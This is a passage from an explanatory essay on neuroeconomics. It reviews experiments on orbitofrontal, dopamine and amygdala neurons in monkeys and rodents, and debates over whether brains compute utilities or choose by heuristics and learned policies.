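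An experiment in Shi's dissertation shows that value inferred from choices can differ from value measured in neurons. Monkeys chose their favourite juice more often when they saw the two offers one after the other than when both appeared together. The offer value cells showed no corresponding change, and the bias arose late in the trial, so it seems that the monkeys valued the juices as before and something else biased their decisions. Someone who had only the choices might have concluded that the favourite juice was worth more to the monkeys when the offers came one after the other.

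The values in the table are still only ordinal utilities, since their square roots would fit the monkey's choices between juices equally well. The neurons' firing rates are roughly linear in the original values, but we need the monkey's choices between gambles to learn which scale fits his preferences.

### Utility curves and dopamine

Stauffer, Lak and Schultz (2014), in *Dopamine Reward Prediction Error Responses Reflect Marginal Utility*, measured utility in two monkeys using a version of the method that gave the radio a utility of 0.7. They began with a gamble that gave equal chances of 0.1 ml and 1.2 ml of juice, and varied a safe amount until the monkey was indifferent between the two options. On one day, the monkey was indifferent at 0.76 ml. If 0.1 ml has a utility of 0 and 1.2 ml a utility of 1, then 0.76 ml has a utility of 0.5. They then paired 0.76 ml with 0.1 ml in one equal-chance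 gamble and with 1.2 ml in another. The safe amounts that matched these gambles had utilities of 0.25 and 0.75. They repeated this process to trace the whole utility curve.

The average prize in the first gamble was only 0.65 ml, so the monkey was willing to give up some juice, on average, to take the risk. Both monkeys generally sought risk when the amounts were small and avoided it when they were large. Their utility curves therefore grew steeper at first, then ran straight, then flattened out. The researchers also tested the curves on 12 gambles they had not used to draw them. The curves predicted how much safe juice the monkeys would accept in place of each gamble better than the gamble's average amount of juice did.

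The slope of such a curve is marginal utility, the extra utility from a little more juice. Stauffer and colleagues compared it with the activity of midbrain dopamine neurons, which fire more when a reward is better than expected and less when it is worse. This pattern is called reward prediction error coding. The researchers recorded from 83 of these neurons while the monkeys saw cues for three gambles and received the results, without making any choices. In every gamble, the better prize was 0.15 ml more than that gamble's average.

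| Equal-chance gamble | Average prize | Slope of the utility curve | Size of the response to the better prize |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 or 0.4 ml | 0.25 ml | Shallower | 0.7 |
| 0.5 or 0.8 ml | 0.65 ml | Steepest | 1.4 |
| 0.9 or 1.2 ml | 1.05 ml | Shallower | 0.6 |

The last column gives effect sizes relative to the neurons' baseline activity. Neurons that tracked millilitres would have responded equally to all three surprises, but the response was about twice as large where the utility curve was steepest. Tested individually, 27 of the 83 neurons showed a statistically significant difference. Across the population, the researchers found no significant relation between the curve and responses to the worse prizes. This may be because dopamine neurons already fire slowly and can't slow much further when a prize disappoints. The researchers also mention that their curves may not have captured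 how monkeys value losses.

They also recorded from 37 more neurons while juice arrived at unpredictable moments, in up to 12 different amounts. The responses correlated with the utility curves at 0.94 in one monkey and 0.97 in the other. These figures are less impressive than they look, because any two quantities that increase with the amount of juice will be correlated. But the result bears on Arrow and Sen's objection that utilities derived from gambles confuse how much someone values a good with how she feels about risk. A curve derived entirely from gambles also fitted the response to juice delivered without any gamble or choice. At least in these two monkeys, the curve seems to have captured something about the value of the juice itself.

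Stauffer and colleagues note that economists treat diminishing marginal utility as an "as if" explanation of why people avoid risk, since economists observe only choices. The dopamine responses suggest that diminishing marginal utility has a counterpart in the brain. To see whether this signal could shape preferences, the researchers fed the recorded responses into a computer model that learns from prediction errors. Like the monkeys, the model came to value the riskier of two gambles more highly, although both had the same average prize. The researchers conclude only that the rest of the brain could learn utility from dopamine neurons' signals, not that utility originates in those neurons.

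The averages also hide differences between individual neurons. In 2020 Will Dabney and colleagues, at Harvard University and the AI company DeepMind, reported that some dopamine neurons in mice respond as if the expected reward were large, and others as if it were small. This would happen if the neurons differed in how much weight they gave good surprises relative to bad ones during learning. Suppose a reward is equally likely to be 0 or 10. A learner that weights both kinds of surprise equally settles on a prediction of 5. One that gives good surprises three times the weight of bad ones settles on 7.5, because the upward pull from a reward of 10 (3 × 2.5) then equals the downward pull from a reward of 0 (7.5). One with the opposite bias settles on 2.5. Together, such neurons carry information about the spread of possible rewards as well as the average.

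Two teams extended this finding in mice in 2025. Adam Lowet and colleagues found that the striatum, a region that receives much of the brain's dopamine, carries information about the spread of rewards, and that different types of cell there favour the upper and lower ends of the range. Margarida Sousa and colleagues found that dopamine neurons also differ in their sensitivity to when a reward will come. A brain could use this information to calculate an expected utility, but it could also respond to risk in ways that violate expected utility theory.

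### Changing choices with an electric current

A signal can match an animal's preferences without helping to produce its choices. In 2020 Sébastien Ballesta, Weikang Shi, Katherine Conen and Padoa-Schioppa stimulated the OFC of three monkeys with electrodes to test whether value signals there affect choices. Shi's dissertation includes a full account.

In the first experiment, two of the monkeys saw two offers of juice one after the other. On about half the trials, the researchers passed a strong current, of at least 100 microamps, through the OFC while one of the offers was on the screen. Current during either offer made the monkeys more likely to choose the other one, and current during the second offer also made their choices more erratic. The researchers concluded that a strong current disrupts the valuation of the offer on the screen and, during the second offer, also disrupts the comparison,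 which the monkey cannot make until it has seen both. The effects faded at lower currents.

Interfering with a brain area can impair a decision for many reasons, so it would be more convincing to raise the value of an option and see the animal choose it more often. This is difficult because cells for the two juices lie side by side in the OFC, and a current excites both. The researchers solved this problem by relying on the way offer value cells adjust their sensitivity to the range of values on offer. Suppose the value of juice A varies between 0 and 10 during a session and that of juice B between 0 and 4, and the cells for each juice use the same range of firing rates, from 0 to 20 spikes per second. If a weak current adds 2 spikes per second to both, it adds the equivalent of 1 unit of value to A but only 0.4 to B. The monkey should therefore choose A more often.

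In the second experiment, two monkeys saw both offers at once while the researchers applied a current of 50 microamps. As predicted, the current tended to shift choices towards the juice with the wider range of values. The correlation between the shift and the difference in ranges was 0.53 in one monkey and 0.29 in the other, so the difference in ranges accounted for about 28% and 8% of the variation in the shift between sessions. The monkeys also responded faster under stimulation, as they normally do when they choose something more valuable. In 33 pairs of consecutive sessions, the researchers kept the juices and the electrode position the same and changed only the ranges, and the bias still tended to follow the ranges.

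This is good evidence that value signals in the OFC affect choices, although the effect was modest and the argument for it was indirect. *Orbitofrontal cortex contributes to the comparison of values underlying economic choices* later found that weak stimulation can also disrupt the comparison of two offers without altering the value of either.

The evidence from damage to the OFC is more mixed. In a standard test, healthy animals that have eaten their fill of one food choose something else when offered a choice. According to Padoa-Schioppa and Cai, monkeys with damage to the central OFC switch much less, but their basic preferences among foods survive. *Medial orbitofrontal inactivation does not affect economic choice* (Gardner, Conroy and colleagues, 2018) reports that switching off the medial part of the OFC in rats did not change how they traded off different goods. Gardner and colleagues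 had previously found the same for the lateral part. But *Neural mechanisms of economic choices in mice* (Kuwabara, Kang and colleagues, 2020) found that switching off a lateral part of the OFC in mice made their choices more erratic and caused the exchange rate between juices to shift unpredictably. It is unclear why the two results differ. If Gardner and colleagues are right about rats, an animal can make consistent trade-offs without the region that seems most likely to represent subjective value in monkeys.

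### The continuity axiom in the amygdala

The experiments so far compare neurons' activity with values inferred from choices. Another approach is to take an axiom of expected utility theory and work out what it implies for neurons. *Value coding by primate amygdala neurons complies with the continuity axiom* (Grabenhorst, Schultz and Ferrari-Toniolo, 2026) takes this approach with the amygdala, a group of nuclei deep in the temporal lobe involved in emotion and reward. Only two previous studies had tested neurons against the continuity axiom, one in the OFC and one in dopamine neurons.

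A monkey that satisfies the axiom has indifference points, just as the woman was indifferent between the radio and the lottery at 70%. The axiom rules out prizes that are infinitely better than others, so a single scale can cover all prizes. A neuron that carries an option's value on such a scale should respond equally to the sure prize and the gamble when the gamble's probability makes the animal indifferent between them.

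Grabenhorst and colleagues first had to find these indifference points in two male macaques. Each monkey chose between a safe amount of juice and a gamble with a larger prize, and the researchers varied the probability of the prize. A losing gamble still gave the monkey 0.05 ml, to keep it motivated. As the probability rose, both monkeys shifted gradually from the safe juice to the gamble. The axiom assumes fixed preferences, but the monkeys' choices varied between trials, so the researchers took the indifference point to be the probability at which a monkey would choose each option half the time.

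Raising the safe amount raised the indifference point, as expected. Both monkeys generally liked risk, and were indifferent at probabilities where the gamble gave less juice on average than the safe option. This made the test more informative, because neurons that tracked the average amount of juice would respond equally to the two options at a different probability from neurons that tracked the monkeys' preferences.

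The researchers then recorded from 156 amygdala neurons while the monkeys made no choices. The monkeys saw a cue for the probability of a reward, then a cue for its size, and then got the result. Of the neurons, 27 responded to probability, 39 to size and only 10 to both. The researchers compared the average response of the probability neurons to three gambles with the average response of the size neurons to a safe reward. The response to a gamble was lower than the response to the safe reward when the monkey would have preferred the safe reward, and higher when it would have preferred the gamble. The two responses did not differ significantly when the monkey would have been indifferent.

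The same pattern appeared in both monkeys, each with its own indifference point, and the match got worse when the researchers swapped safe rewards between the animals. However, the researchers compared two sets of neurons after putting their activity on a common scale, and finding no significant difference does not prove that two responses are equal.

Recordings made during choices allowed a better test, because the researchers could compare the same neuron's responses to different options. They reanalysed data on 233 neurons from an earlier experiment, in which the same two monkeys saw two options in turn and then picked one. A bar showed the size of each reward, but the monkeys had to learn its probability from experience. When the first option appeared, 24 neurons responded only to probability, 48 only to size and 28 to both.

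For each of those 28 neurons, the researchers calculated a neuronal indifference point. In an invented example, a neuron fires 8 times a second for a fixed option B and 5 + 10p times a second for option A, where p is the probability that A yields a reward. The two rates are equal when p is 0.3, so this is the neuron's indifference point. If the monkey also chooses A and B equally often when p is 0.3, the neuron matches the monkey's behaviour.

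The researchers repeated this for many pairs of options, such as 18 for one neuron and 26 for another. The neuronal and behavioural indifference points were significantly correlated in 16 of the 28 neurons that combined size and probability. Those 16 were only about 7% of all the neurons recorded in this task. When the researchers included three later periods in each trial, 61 neurons responded to both size and probability at some point, and 32 of 74 tests showed a significant correlation.

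The average gap between the neuronal and behavioural points was close to zero (0.008), so the neurons did not consistently overvalue or undervalue the gambles. But the standard deviation was 0.29 on a scale from 0 to 1, so an estimate from a single neuron could easily be far off. In the larger set of tests, the points matched much better than in shuffled data. The value signal seems real but noisy, and the brain would presumably have to pool signals from many such neurons to make choices as consistent as the monkeys' were.

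An agent can satisfy the continuity axiom without maximising expected utility. Grabenhorst and colleagues point out that prospect theory, a rival account in which people and animals distort probabilities, also keeps the axiom. It fitted one monkey's choices better than expected utility theory did, and the two theories fitted the other monkey's choices about equally well. The researchers did not test whether the neurons satisfied the independence axiom, which requires an agent to weight utilities by undistorted probabilities. They also acknowledge that a neuron could comply with continuity because its response increases with both size and probability. The evidence for subjective value therefore comes from the match between the neurons' responses and each monkey's own indifference points. This evidence supports a single scale of value that reflects preferences, but not specifically the scale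 that von Neumann and Morgenstern derived.

### How a circuit could compute value

Expected utility theory requires multiplication, but the connections between neurons mostly add their inputs. In *A neural circuit framework for economic choice*, Battista, Padoa-Schioppa and Wang (2026) used simulated neural networks to investigate how a brain might overcome this limitation. Each network had excitatory and inhibitory units in a ratio of four to one, and learned by trial and error from rewards. Its tasks included choosing between two goods in varying amounts, between risky offers, between bundles of goods and among three goods.

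All 20 networks learned to pick the most valuable offer more than 90% of the time. They could also handle offers they had never met in training, which a memorised list of choices could not do. Although nobody had designed them to, they developed units that resembled the offer value, chosen value and chosen juice cells of the OFC. The input connections stored the relative values of the goods and approximated quantity times probability well. The internal connections then made the options compete until one won. When the researchers removed these internal connections, the network could no longer choose, but it still carried information about value.

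These networks, then, contain something very like a utility function in a definite place, and it causes their choices. This shows that a fairly realistic circuit can work this way, but it is weaker evidence that monkeys' brains do. Battista and colleagues gave each good a true value and rewarded the networks accordingly, which encouraged them to develop a scale of value. A monkey choosing between grape juice and peppermint tea has no correct exchange rate to learn.

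### Goods or actions?

A monkey that wants juice gets it by moving its eyes or hand. Some neuroscientists think the brain assigns values to these movements and compares them directly. Others think the brain first decides which good it wants and then works out how to get it.

Padoa-Schioppa and Assad's results favour the view that the brain compares goods rather than movements. Their offer value cells responded in the same way whether a juice appeared on the left or the right, and their chosen value cells responded in the same way whichever direction the monkey had to look. However, looking left took the monkey no more effort than looking right. When one option takes more effort, a decision has to take account of the action. The brain could do this by combining the value of the juice with the effort of the movement in a motor area, and then comparing movements. Or it could treat the effort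 as one more feature of the good. Cai and Padoa-Schioppa (2019) argue for the second possibility in *Neuronal evidence for good-based economic decisions under variable action costs*.

*Neuronal activity in dorsal anterior cingulate cortex during economic choices* supports their conclusion by comparing two brain regions in the same animals. Neurons in the OFC carried offer values that included the effort the action required, but carried no signal for the eye movement. Neurons in the dorsal anterior cingulate cortex, near the midline of the frontal lobe, showed the reverse pattern. The timing of neural signals also supports the conclusion. In *Sequential selection of economic good and action in medial frontal cortex*, Chen and Stuphorn (2015) recorded from an area that helps to control eye movements while monkeys chose between gambles. The neurons signalled the chosen gamble about 100 milliseconds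 before they signalled the movement needed to obtain it.

Other findings suggest that the answer varies. *Trial-Type Dependent Frames of Reference for Value Comparison* reports evidence that the brain compares goods in one type of trial and actions in another, and proposes that it uses whichever comparison suits the situation. In mice, Kuwabara and colleagues found the same three groups of cells as in monkeys, but the mouse cells responded to options according to their location.

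It can also be hard to say what counts as a good. Padoa-Schioppa and Cai discuss an experiment in which OFC activity depended on whether a monkey had just looked at a target on the left or on the right. This looks like a signal for an action or a place, but they suggest that the neurons represented the identity of the chosen target, since only position distinguished the two targets. They may be right, but a theory that can reinterpret spatial signals this way becomes difficult to refute.

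If the brain compared only actions, expected utility theory could still describe the result, because it assigns expected utilities to acts as well as utilities to outcomes. But the neural signals would then correspond to the values of whole options, and researchers would have to infer any utility function for outcomes from them. The good-based view also becomes more complicated if effort counts as a feature of the good, because apple juice that is easy to get is then a different outcome from apple juice that is hard to get. The neurons would be assigning values to outcomes described in quite fine detail, much as a theorist might treat £100 when inflation is low and £100 when inflation is high as different outcomes.

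### From monkeys to people

These experiments used a few highly trained animals. Grabenhorst and colleagues trained one monkey for about 24 months and the other for 18. Stauffer and colleagues gave their monkeys more than 10,000 trials with each gamble. The rewards were mostly sips of juice, and the largest in the dopamine experiment was 1.2 ml. Much of the evidence also comes from two laboratories. Padoa-Schioppa is an author of most of the OFC studies described here, and Wolfram Schultz is an author of both the 2014 dopamine study and the amygdala study.

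Training makes it possible to measure preferences precisely, but it might also create some of the consistency that researchers find. An animal that has compared the same few juices thousands of times has had ample opportunity to settle on an exchange rate between them. The completeness axiom requires an agent to be able to compare any two options, including ones it has never considered. Experiments with a few familiar goods can't show that a brain already has values for all of them.

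Brain-imaging studies provide some direct evidence from people. Padoa-Schioppa and Cai review studies in which people traded money against food, delays and risks, or weighed the number of lives at stake in an imaginary rescue against the chance of success. All found activity related to subjective value in the central or medial OFC. But the activity was often closer to the midline than the neurons recorded in monkeys, and in an area with different connections. Padoa-Schioppa and Cai call this discrepancy puzzling and suggest that the regions may not correspond exactly across species, that scanners pick up a poor signal from the central OFC, or that the monkeys' long training makes a difference.

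Electrodes avoid some of the problems with scanners. *Electrophysiological population dynamics reveal context dependencies during decision making* describes an experiment in which epilepsy patients with electrodes in their brains bid for snacks in auctions. Electrical activity at many sites, including some in the OFC, increased with the value the patients placed on a snack. Such widespread value signals make it harder to identify any one region as the place where the brain stores utilities.

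Damage to the OFC also affects people's choices. In a study by Nathalie Camille and colleagues that Padoa-Schioppa and Cai discuss, patients with such damage chose between combinations of foods. Their preferences were cyclic (preferring A to B, B to C, and C to A, for example) more often than those of healthy people. This fits the idea that the OFC helps keep choices consistent, although the injuries were usually too large to show which part of the OFC matters.

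In a news release from WashU Medicine, Padoa-Schioppa suggested that the circuit he studies in monkeys underlies every human choice based on subjective preference, probably including whom to marry. But the monkeys had learned what each cue was worth by sampling the juice repeatedly. People choose a spouse or a career only a few times, and must judge its value to them without having tried the alternatives.

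## Could the brain choose without computing values?

Neurons could carry signals that match an animal's preferences even if the animal did not choose by comparing values. In *The case against economic values in the orbitofrontal cortex* (2021), the neuroscientists Hayden and Niv argued that their colleagues had taken it as an axiom that the brain computes values, when this is only a hypothesis. They accept that the brain can compute values when it needs to, but doubt that it usually does. They think simpler processes could explain many of the choices neuroeconomists study.

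Hayden and Niv argue against a narrow concept of value, in which value is a scalar, or single number, that reflects the worth of an item or outcome. It is in a common currency, so one could compare the value of an orange with that of an hour's rest. It is also cardinal, by which they mean that an option has its own value, not just a rank among the alternatives. Von Neumann and Morgenstern's utilities fit this description, except that their zero and unit are arbitrary.

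Many choices don't seem to require computing values. Someone choosing between an orange and a car may take the orange if she is very thirsty, and will take the car if she has to travel. Precise values would be most useful when two options are nearly equal, but then it hardly matters which one she takes, so she could pick at random or repeat her last choice. Hayden and Niv also mention that people spend time comparing brands of tuna, even though that time is worth more to them than the money they could save. If the brain routinely valued time and money on a common scale, people should be better at weighing one against the other.

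### What else could the neurons be signalling?

A valuable option attracts an animal's attention, makes it move more vigorously and prompts it to plan particular actions. Neurons that responded to any of these would also seem to respond to value. Researchers can control for some of them, such as the effort of a movement. Action plans are an unlikely explanation for the offer value cells in monkeys, which responded the same way whether a juice appeared on the left or the right. Attention is harder to exclude, because an animal can shift it without moving its eyes.

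Neurons might also signal which option is present, regardless of its value. Suppose a neuron responds to three juices with three arbitrary firing rates. Those rates can come in six orders, one rising with the monkey's preferences and one falling, so a third of such neurons would seem to encode value by chance. Hayden and Niv note that the OFC contains neurons of both kinds, along with a majority that show no relation to value. But this explanation is less plausible for the chosen value cells, whose activity follows a monkey's exchange rate between juices across many amounts.

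Hayden and Niv propose a stricter test. Researchers would show a monkey two pictures at once, each promising 0.1 ml of juice, then a different picture promising 0.2 ml, and compare how the neurons respond. Both offers total 0.2 ml, so they should have the same value whatever the shape of the monkey's utility curve. Neurons that signalled the identity of a picture would have no reason to respond equally. Hayden and Niv knew of no one who had done this experiment. Even a positive result would leave some doubt, because neurons that tracked the volume of juice would also pass the test.

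They also argue that appeals to value can become circular. An apple may be worth less to someone who has just eaten an orange, and people come to prefer a snack after researchers direct their attention to it. A theorist can always say that the value has changed, but if value can depend on anything that has just happened, it adds nothing to an explanation based on the recent events themselves. A similar problem arises when theorists redescribe outcomes to fit whatever a person does.

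To show that a neuron signals value and not merely preference, researchers would need a case in which the two differ. Hayden and Niv doubt that researchers can find one, because there is no independent standard for value. They cite evidence that OFC activity changes when researchers alter preferences by methods that shouldn't affect what the goods are worth. However, Shi's monkeys may provide such a case, since the order of the offers biased their choices but not the activity of their offer value cells.

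### Prices that contradict choices

In three experiments reported in *Reversals of Preference Between Bids and Choices in Gambling Decisions*, the psychologists Lichtenstein and Slovic (1971) asked people to choose between two bets and later to price each bet separately. One bet in each pair, the P bet, was more likely to win, and the other, the $ bet, had a larger prize. People who chose the P bet often put a higher price on the $ bet. If people consulted a single utility function for every decision, these two ways of measuring it should agree.

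Suppose the P bet is a 90% chance of $4 and the $ bet is a 30% chance of $14. A woman chooses the P bet, but says it is worth $3.50 to her and the $ bet is worth $5. If we take her prices at face value, she finds the P bet exactly as good as $3.50 and the $ bet exactly as good as $5. Since she prefers $5 to $3.50, she should prefer the $ bet, but she chose the P bet, so no utility function fits all her answers.

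Lichtenstein and Slovic explained these preference reversals by proposing that people who name a price start with the amount they could win and adjust it downwards for the bet's other features. When people choose between bets, they have no such starting point, so the prize has less influence. Eye-tracking evidence fits this explanation, since people look more at the amounts when they name a price and more at the probabilities when they choose. In *Response-Induced Reversals of Preference in Gambling*, Lichtenstein and Slovic found the same reversals among customers of a Las Vegas casino, even for bets that lose money on average.

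Lichtenstein and Slovic concluded that people construct their preferences when asked, rather than looking them up in an existing utility function. Hayden and Niv take this to mean that people work out each choice from the options in front of them, without first giving each option a value on a common scale.

The reversals are good evidence against a fixed utility function that people consult for every task, but weaker evidence that people choose without computing values. The woman might compute a value for each bet every time, but give more weight to the prize when she has to name a price. It is hard to see how she could price a single bet without computing something like a value. Padoa-Schioppa also denies that the brain stores values in advance. In *Dialogue on economic choice* (2015), he and the neuroscientist Geoffrey Schoenbaum, whose group ran the rat experiments on trading off goods,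 agree that the brain computes values "on the fly".

### Choosing for one reason

Hayden and Niv's case depends on there being other ways to choose. One is the priority heuristic, a rule of thumb for choosing between gambles that Brandstätter, Gigerenzer and Hertwig, in *The Priority Heuristic*, proposed in 2006. For gambles without losses, *Testing process predictions of models of risky choice* gives steps that amount to the following:

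1. Compare the worst outcomes. If they differ by at least a tenth of the largest prize, choose the gamble with the better worst outcome.
2. Otherwise, compare the chances of getting the worst outcome. If they differ by at least 10 percentage points, choose the gamble with the smaller chance.
3. Otherwise, choose the gamble with the larger best outcome.

Fisher, Larue and Schmidt (2025) give an example in *Testing the Generalizability of the Priority Heuristic to Two-Stage Decision Making Tasks*. One gamble offers equal chances of $60 and $40, and the other offers equal chances of $80 and $20. To maximise expected utility, a person would have to combine the prizes and probabilities into a total for each gamble. If she uses the priority heuristic instead, she takes the first gamble because its worst outcome is $20 better, and $20 is more than a tenth of the largest prize, $80. She doesn't compare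 the probabilities or the best prizes.

The heuristic can also produce preferences that no set of values would fit. In this invented example, each gamble pays nothing if it loses.

| Gamble | Chance of winning | Prize |
|---|---|---|
| X | 45% | $40 |
| Y | 38% | $50 |
| Z | 31% | $60 |

The worst outcome is always nothing, so the first step never decides the choice. The chances for X and Y differ by only 7 points, so the person goes on to the third step and chooses Y over X. For the same reason, she chooses Z over Y. But the chances for X and Z differ by 14 points, so at the second step she chooses X over Z.

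Brandstätter and his co-authors reported that their heuristic predicts several well-known patterns in people's choices, including buying both lottery tickets and insurance. Hayden and Niv add that when people can choose which facts to uncover about their options, they tend to compare the options one feature at a time. Someone looking for a flat might compare all the rents and then all the neighbourhoods. If she were computing a total value for each flat, we would expect her to study each one fully before moving on to the next.

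Most later tests of the priority heuristic have counted against it. Fisher and colleagues review evidence that rival theories often predict choices better, especially on gambles chosen because the theories' predictions differ. People's decision times also depend on features they would never reach if they stopped at the first sufficient reason. In an experiment Fisher and colleagues reanalysed, 100 people had to play a gamble once and could then play it again. They decided about the second round both in advance and after seeing the first result, and their two decisions often differed. The original heuristic can't explain this. Fisher and colleagues extended it so that people add the first result to the later prizes, but the extended version predicted less risk-taking than the participants showed.

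The failure of one heuristic doesn't show that people compute values, since there are many other value-free theories. Some make exactly the same predictions as a theory with values, as Hayden and the cognitive scientist Steven Piantadosi pointed out in *Utility-free heuristic models of two-option choice* (2015). Someone choosing between a 60% chance of $50 and a 40% chance of $80 can maximise her expected winnings in two ways. She can multiply each gamble's chance (p) by its prize (R), get $30 and $32, and choose the second gamble. Or she can notice that the first gamble's chance is 1.5 times as high but the second gamble's prize is 1.6 times as large, and choose the second because 1.6 is bigger. The second method never computes a value for either gamble, but it always agrees with the first, because p₁ × R₁ is greater than p₂ × R₂ exactly when p₁/p₂ is greater than R₂/R₁.

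Padoa-Schioppa (2015), in a commentary also titled *Utility-free heuristic models of two-option choice*, replied that this works only when the options differ along measurable dimensions. One probability can be larger than another, but it makes no sense to say that apple flavour is larger than orange flavour. He argued that people can compare the two flavours only by computing their subjective values, and that they make such comparisons whenever they exchange money for something else. Piantadosi and Hayden (2015), in *Response*, answered that a lookup table could assign each flavour a number, which the brain could then use as it would a probability. Their algebra then still works, but they concede much of Padoa-Schioppa's point, because a table that puts apple and orange on one scale is already a simple common currency. The brain would avoid only the further step of combining flavour with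 quantity.

A process that computes no values can also generate signals that look like values. Hayden and Niv's example is a swarm of bees choosing a new home. Potential sites differ in about 20 important ways, but each scout checks only three or four of them, and not very accurately. Back at the swarm, the scout signals how good the site seemed. The sites then compete for supporters, mostly through positive feedback. A scout's signal correlates with the site's overall value, although no bee has calculated that value.

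### Learning what to do

Another way to choose without values is to learn a policy, a rule that gives the probability of each action in a situation. Hayden and Niv's main example is the actor-critic model from reinforcement learning, the study of how agents learn from rewards. The critic predicts how much reward the situation will bring, averaged over whatever the animal tends to do there. The actor stores only how strongly the animal tends towards each action. A reward better than the critic predicted strengthens the tendency towards the last action, and a worse one weakens it.

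Suppose an animal can press lever A for two drops of juice or lever B for one drop. It has pressed both equally often, so the critic predicts 1.5 drops. In this simplified version, the actor adds the whole surprise to the tendency to press the chosen lever, and the critic adds a fifth of the surprise to its prediction.

| Trial | Choice | Drops | Critic's prediction | Surprise | New tendency for A | New tendency for B |
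|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | A | 2 | 1.5 | +0.5 | 0.5 | 0 |
| 2 | B | 1 | 1.6 | −0.6 | 0.5 | −0.6 |
| 3 | A | 2 | 1.48 | +0.52 | 1.02 | −0.6 |

The animal now favours A, but it has no stored value for either lever. The tendency for B is negative even though B always gives juice. As the animal presses A more often, the critic's prediction approaches two drops, so the surprises from A shrink to zero and the tendency for A stops growing.

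Tendencies can lose almost all information about value. Hayden and Niv imagine four actions that bring 1, 2, 3 and 3 drops. An actor may end up with weights of 0, 0, 1 and 0, so it always takes the third action. The fourth action is just as good, but it has the same weight as the worst one.

Some experiments suggest that people learn in this way. In a study by Stefano Palminteri and colleagues, people learned which of two options brought rewards more often, and which of two others brought punishments less often. Later, they chose between the worse of the rewarding options and the better of the punishing ones. They tended to choose the punishing option, as they would if they had simply learned to pick it in its original pair and to avoid the rewarding option in the other pair. Learning values on a single scale can't explain this. But people would make the same mistake if they learned how good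 each option was compared with the average of its pair, so the result doesn't rule out values of this more limited kind.

The actor-critic model also relies on a scale of value at another stage. If an animal sometimes receives juice and sometimes food, the critic must use a single scale to predict both and to measure surprise, the difference between the reward predicted and the reward received. Hayden and Niv acknowledge that reinforcement learning presupposes a common currency for rewards in this sense, though it need not be as consistent as economists require. Stauffer and colleagues recorded dopamine signals that followed monkeys' marginal utility, and an actor could learn from surprise signals of this kind. An animal could therefore have something like utilities for the outcomes it receives without computing values for its options when it chooses.

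### Value signals in the rat

In most choice experiments, animals choose between the same items they learn about, so it is hard to tell whether a value signal contributes to choosing or to learning. *Value representations in the rodent orbitofrontal cortex drive learning, not choice* (Miller, Botvinick and Brody, 2022) separated the two with a two-step task. A rat first poked its nose into one of two choice ports. One choice port made the left outcome port light up 80% of the time and the right one 20%, and the other choice port had the opposite odds. The rat then had to go to the lit port, where it might get a drop of water. At any time, one outcome port gave water on 80% of visits and the other on 20%, and these chances switched without warning.

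The rats therefore learned about the outcome ports but chose between the choice ports. Their behaviour fitted a model in which they planned ahead. If a rat estimates the value of the left outcome port at 0.8 and the right at 0.2, the choice port that leads left 80% of the time is worth 0.8 × 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.68, and the other is worth 0.32.

Miller and colleagues recorded 477 units of activity, each from one or more neurons, in the orbitofrontal cortex (OFC) of six rats. The value of the outcome port affected 36% of the units. Only 7% responded to the difference in value between the choice ports, and 13% to the value of the port the rat chose. The researchers then used light to silence the OFC in nine other rats. Silencing it while a rat was at the outcome port made the next choice depend less on planning. Silencing it between then and the next choice had no significant effect.

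The details of this effect suggest that the OFC helps rats learn values. In the model, a rat updates an outcome port's value by combining the old estimate, which sums up earlier trials, with the latest result. When the researchers silenced the OFC, the latest result kept its influence on the next choice, but the results of the two trials before it lost some of theirs. In simulations, this pattern appeared only when the researchers disrupted the old estimate's role in learning, not when they disrupted the comparison of the choice ports.

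These results are evidence against the idea that rats compare options in the OFC, but they don't support the idea that rats choose without computing values. The model that fitted the rats' behaviour still computes a value for each choice port, and Miller and colleagues propose to look for the region that uses those values. The experiment also couldn't test for a common currency, because the only reward was a drop of water of fixed size.

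Gardner and colleagues used two flavours of food pellet, so their task was closer to the one with monkeys and juices. The rats' exchange rates between flavours stayed the same when light silenced the medial OFC. The same method made the rats give up slightly earlier in a task that required more and more work for each reward, which suggests that the silencing worked. The researchers also found no effect in the early, middle or late part of about eight weeks of testing. They couldn't exclude a small effect, and the rats already knew the pellets well.

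The OFC may matter more when an animal has to change its preferences. Miller and colleagues describe two later experiments in which Gardner's group silenced the OFC in rats. Rats normally choose a flavour less after eating their fill of it, and silencing the OFC impaired this change. Their preferences between two familiar flavours are unstable when the pairing is new but normally settle within a session, and silencing impaired that too. Miller and colleagues suggest that the OFC may help to update an animal's strategy whenever new information arrives. In their own task, this would happen between trials. In a monkey's choice between juices, it might happen after the offers appear and before the monkey decides, which could explain why stimulation changes the choice.

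### Maps and needs

Some neuroscientists think the OFC's main function is to represent a cognitive map, a network of the situations an agent may be in and how one leads to another. *Taking stock of value in the orbitofrontal cortex* (Knudsen and Wallis, 2022) illustrates this with a visit to a restaurant. A diner's empty table may look the same before she orders and after she eats, but she should ask for the menu in the first case and the bill in the second, so she has to know where she is in the sequence. The map also helps when her goals change. If a friend persuades her to eat more healthily, she can skip dessert and ask for the bill without learning by trial and error.

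The map theory explains why monkeys with OFC damage can keep their food preferences but fail to adjust them after eating their fill of one food. It also fits evidence that OFC neurons signal the rule an animal is currently following, which isn't a value. But Barack (2025) points out two problems with the theory in *Theory Change in Cognitive Neurobiology*. Other regions, such as the hippocampus, also represent such maps, and monkeys with extensive OFC damage performed normally in a task that required them to track a hidden strategy.

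A map can't determine a choice unless something on it is worth reaching. Knudsen and Wallis describe how an agent can combine the map with the location of rewards to calculate the value of each situation. So although the map theory is a rival account of what the OFC does, it still allows for values to be computed somewhere in the process.

In *Where does value come from?* (2019), the psychologists Juechems and Summerfield ask how an animal gets its values. A video game awards points, but the natural world supplies only sensations, such as the taste of an apple, and the animal has to work out what they are worth. Juechems and Summerfield propose that animals keep track of their current internal state and a desired one, and try to reduce the distance between them.

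For example, if an animal lacks 1 unit of food and 3 of water, its straight-line distance from its desired state is √(1² + 3²) ≈ 3.16.

| Lacks (food, water) | Offer | Distance before | Distance after | Reduction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1, 3 | 1 food | 3.16 | 3.00 | 0.16 |
| 1, 3 | 1 water | 3.16 | 2.24 | 0.93 |
| 3, 3 | 2 food | 4.24 | 3.16 | 1.08 |
| 3, 3 | 1 food and 1 water | 4.24 | 2.83 | 1.41 |

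The first animal prefers water because it is mainly thirsty. The second prefers a mixture of food and water to the same number of units of food alone. Juechems and Summerfield suggest that people also have desired states for things like financial stability and moral worth.

On this theory, food has no fixed value, because its value depends on everything else the animal lacks. But the reduction in distance is still a single number for each offer, and the animal chooses the offer with the largest reduction. In effect, the animal has a utility function over its internal states. The theory counts against the idea that the brain stores a fixed value for each good, but it supports the broader idea that the brain compares options on one scale.

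### What stimulation adds

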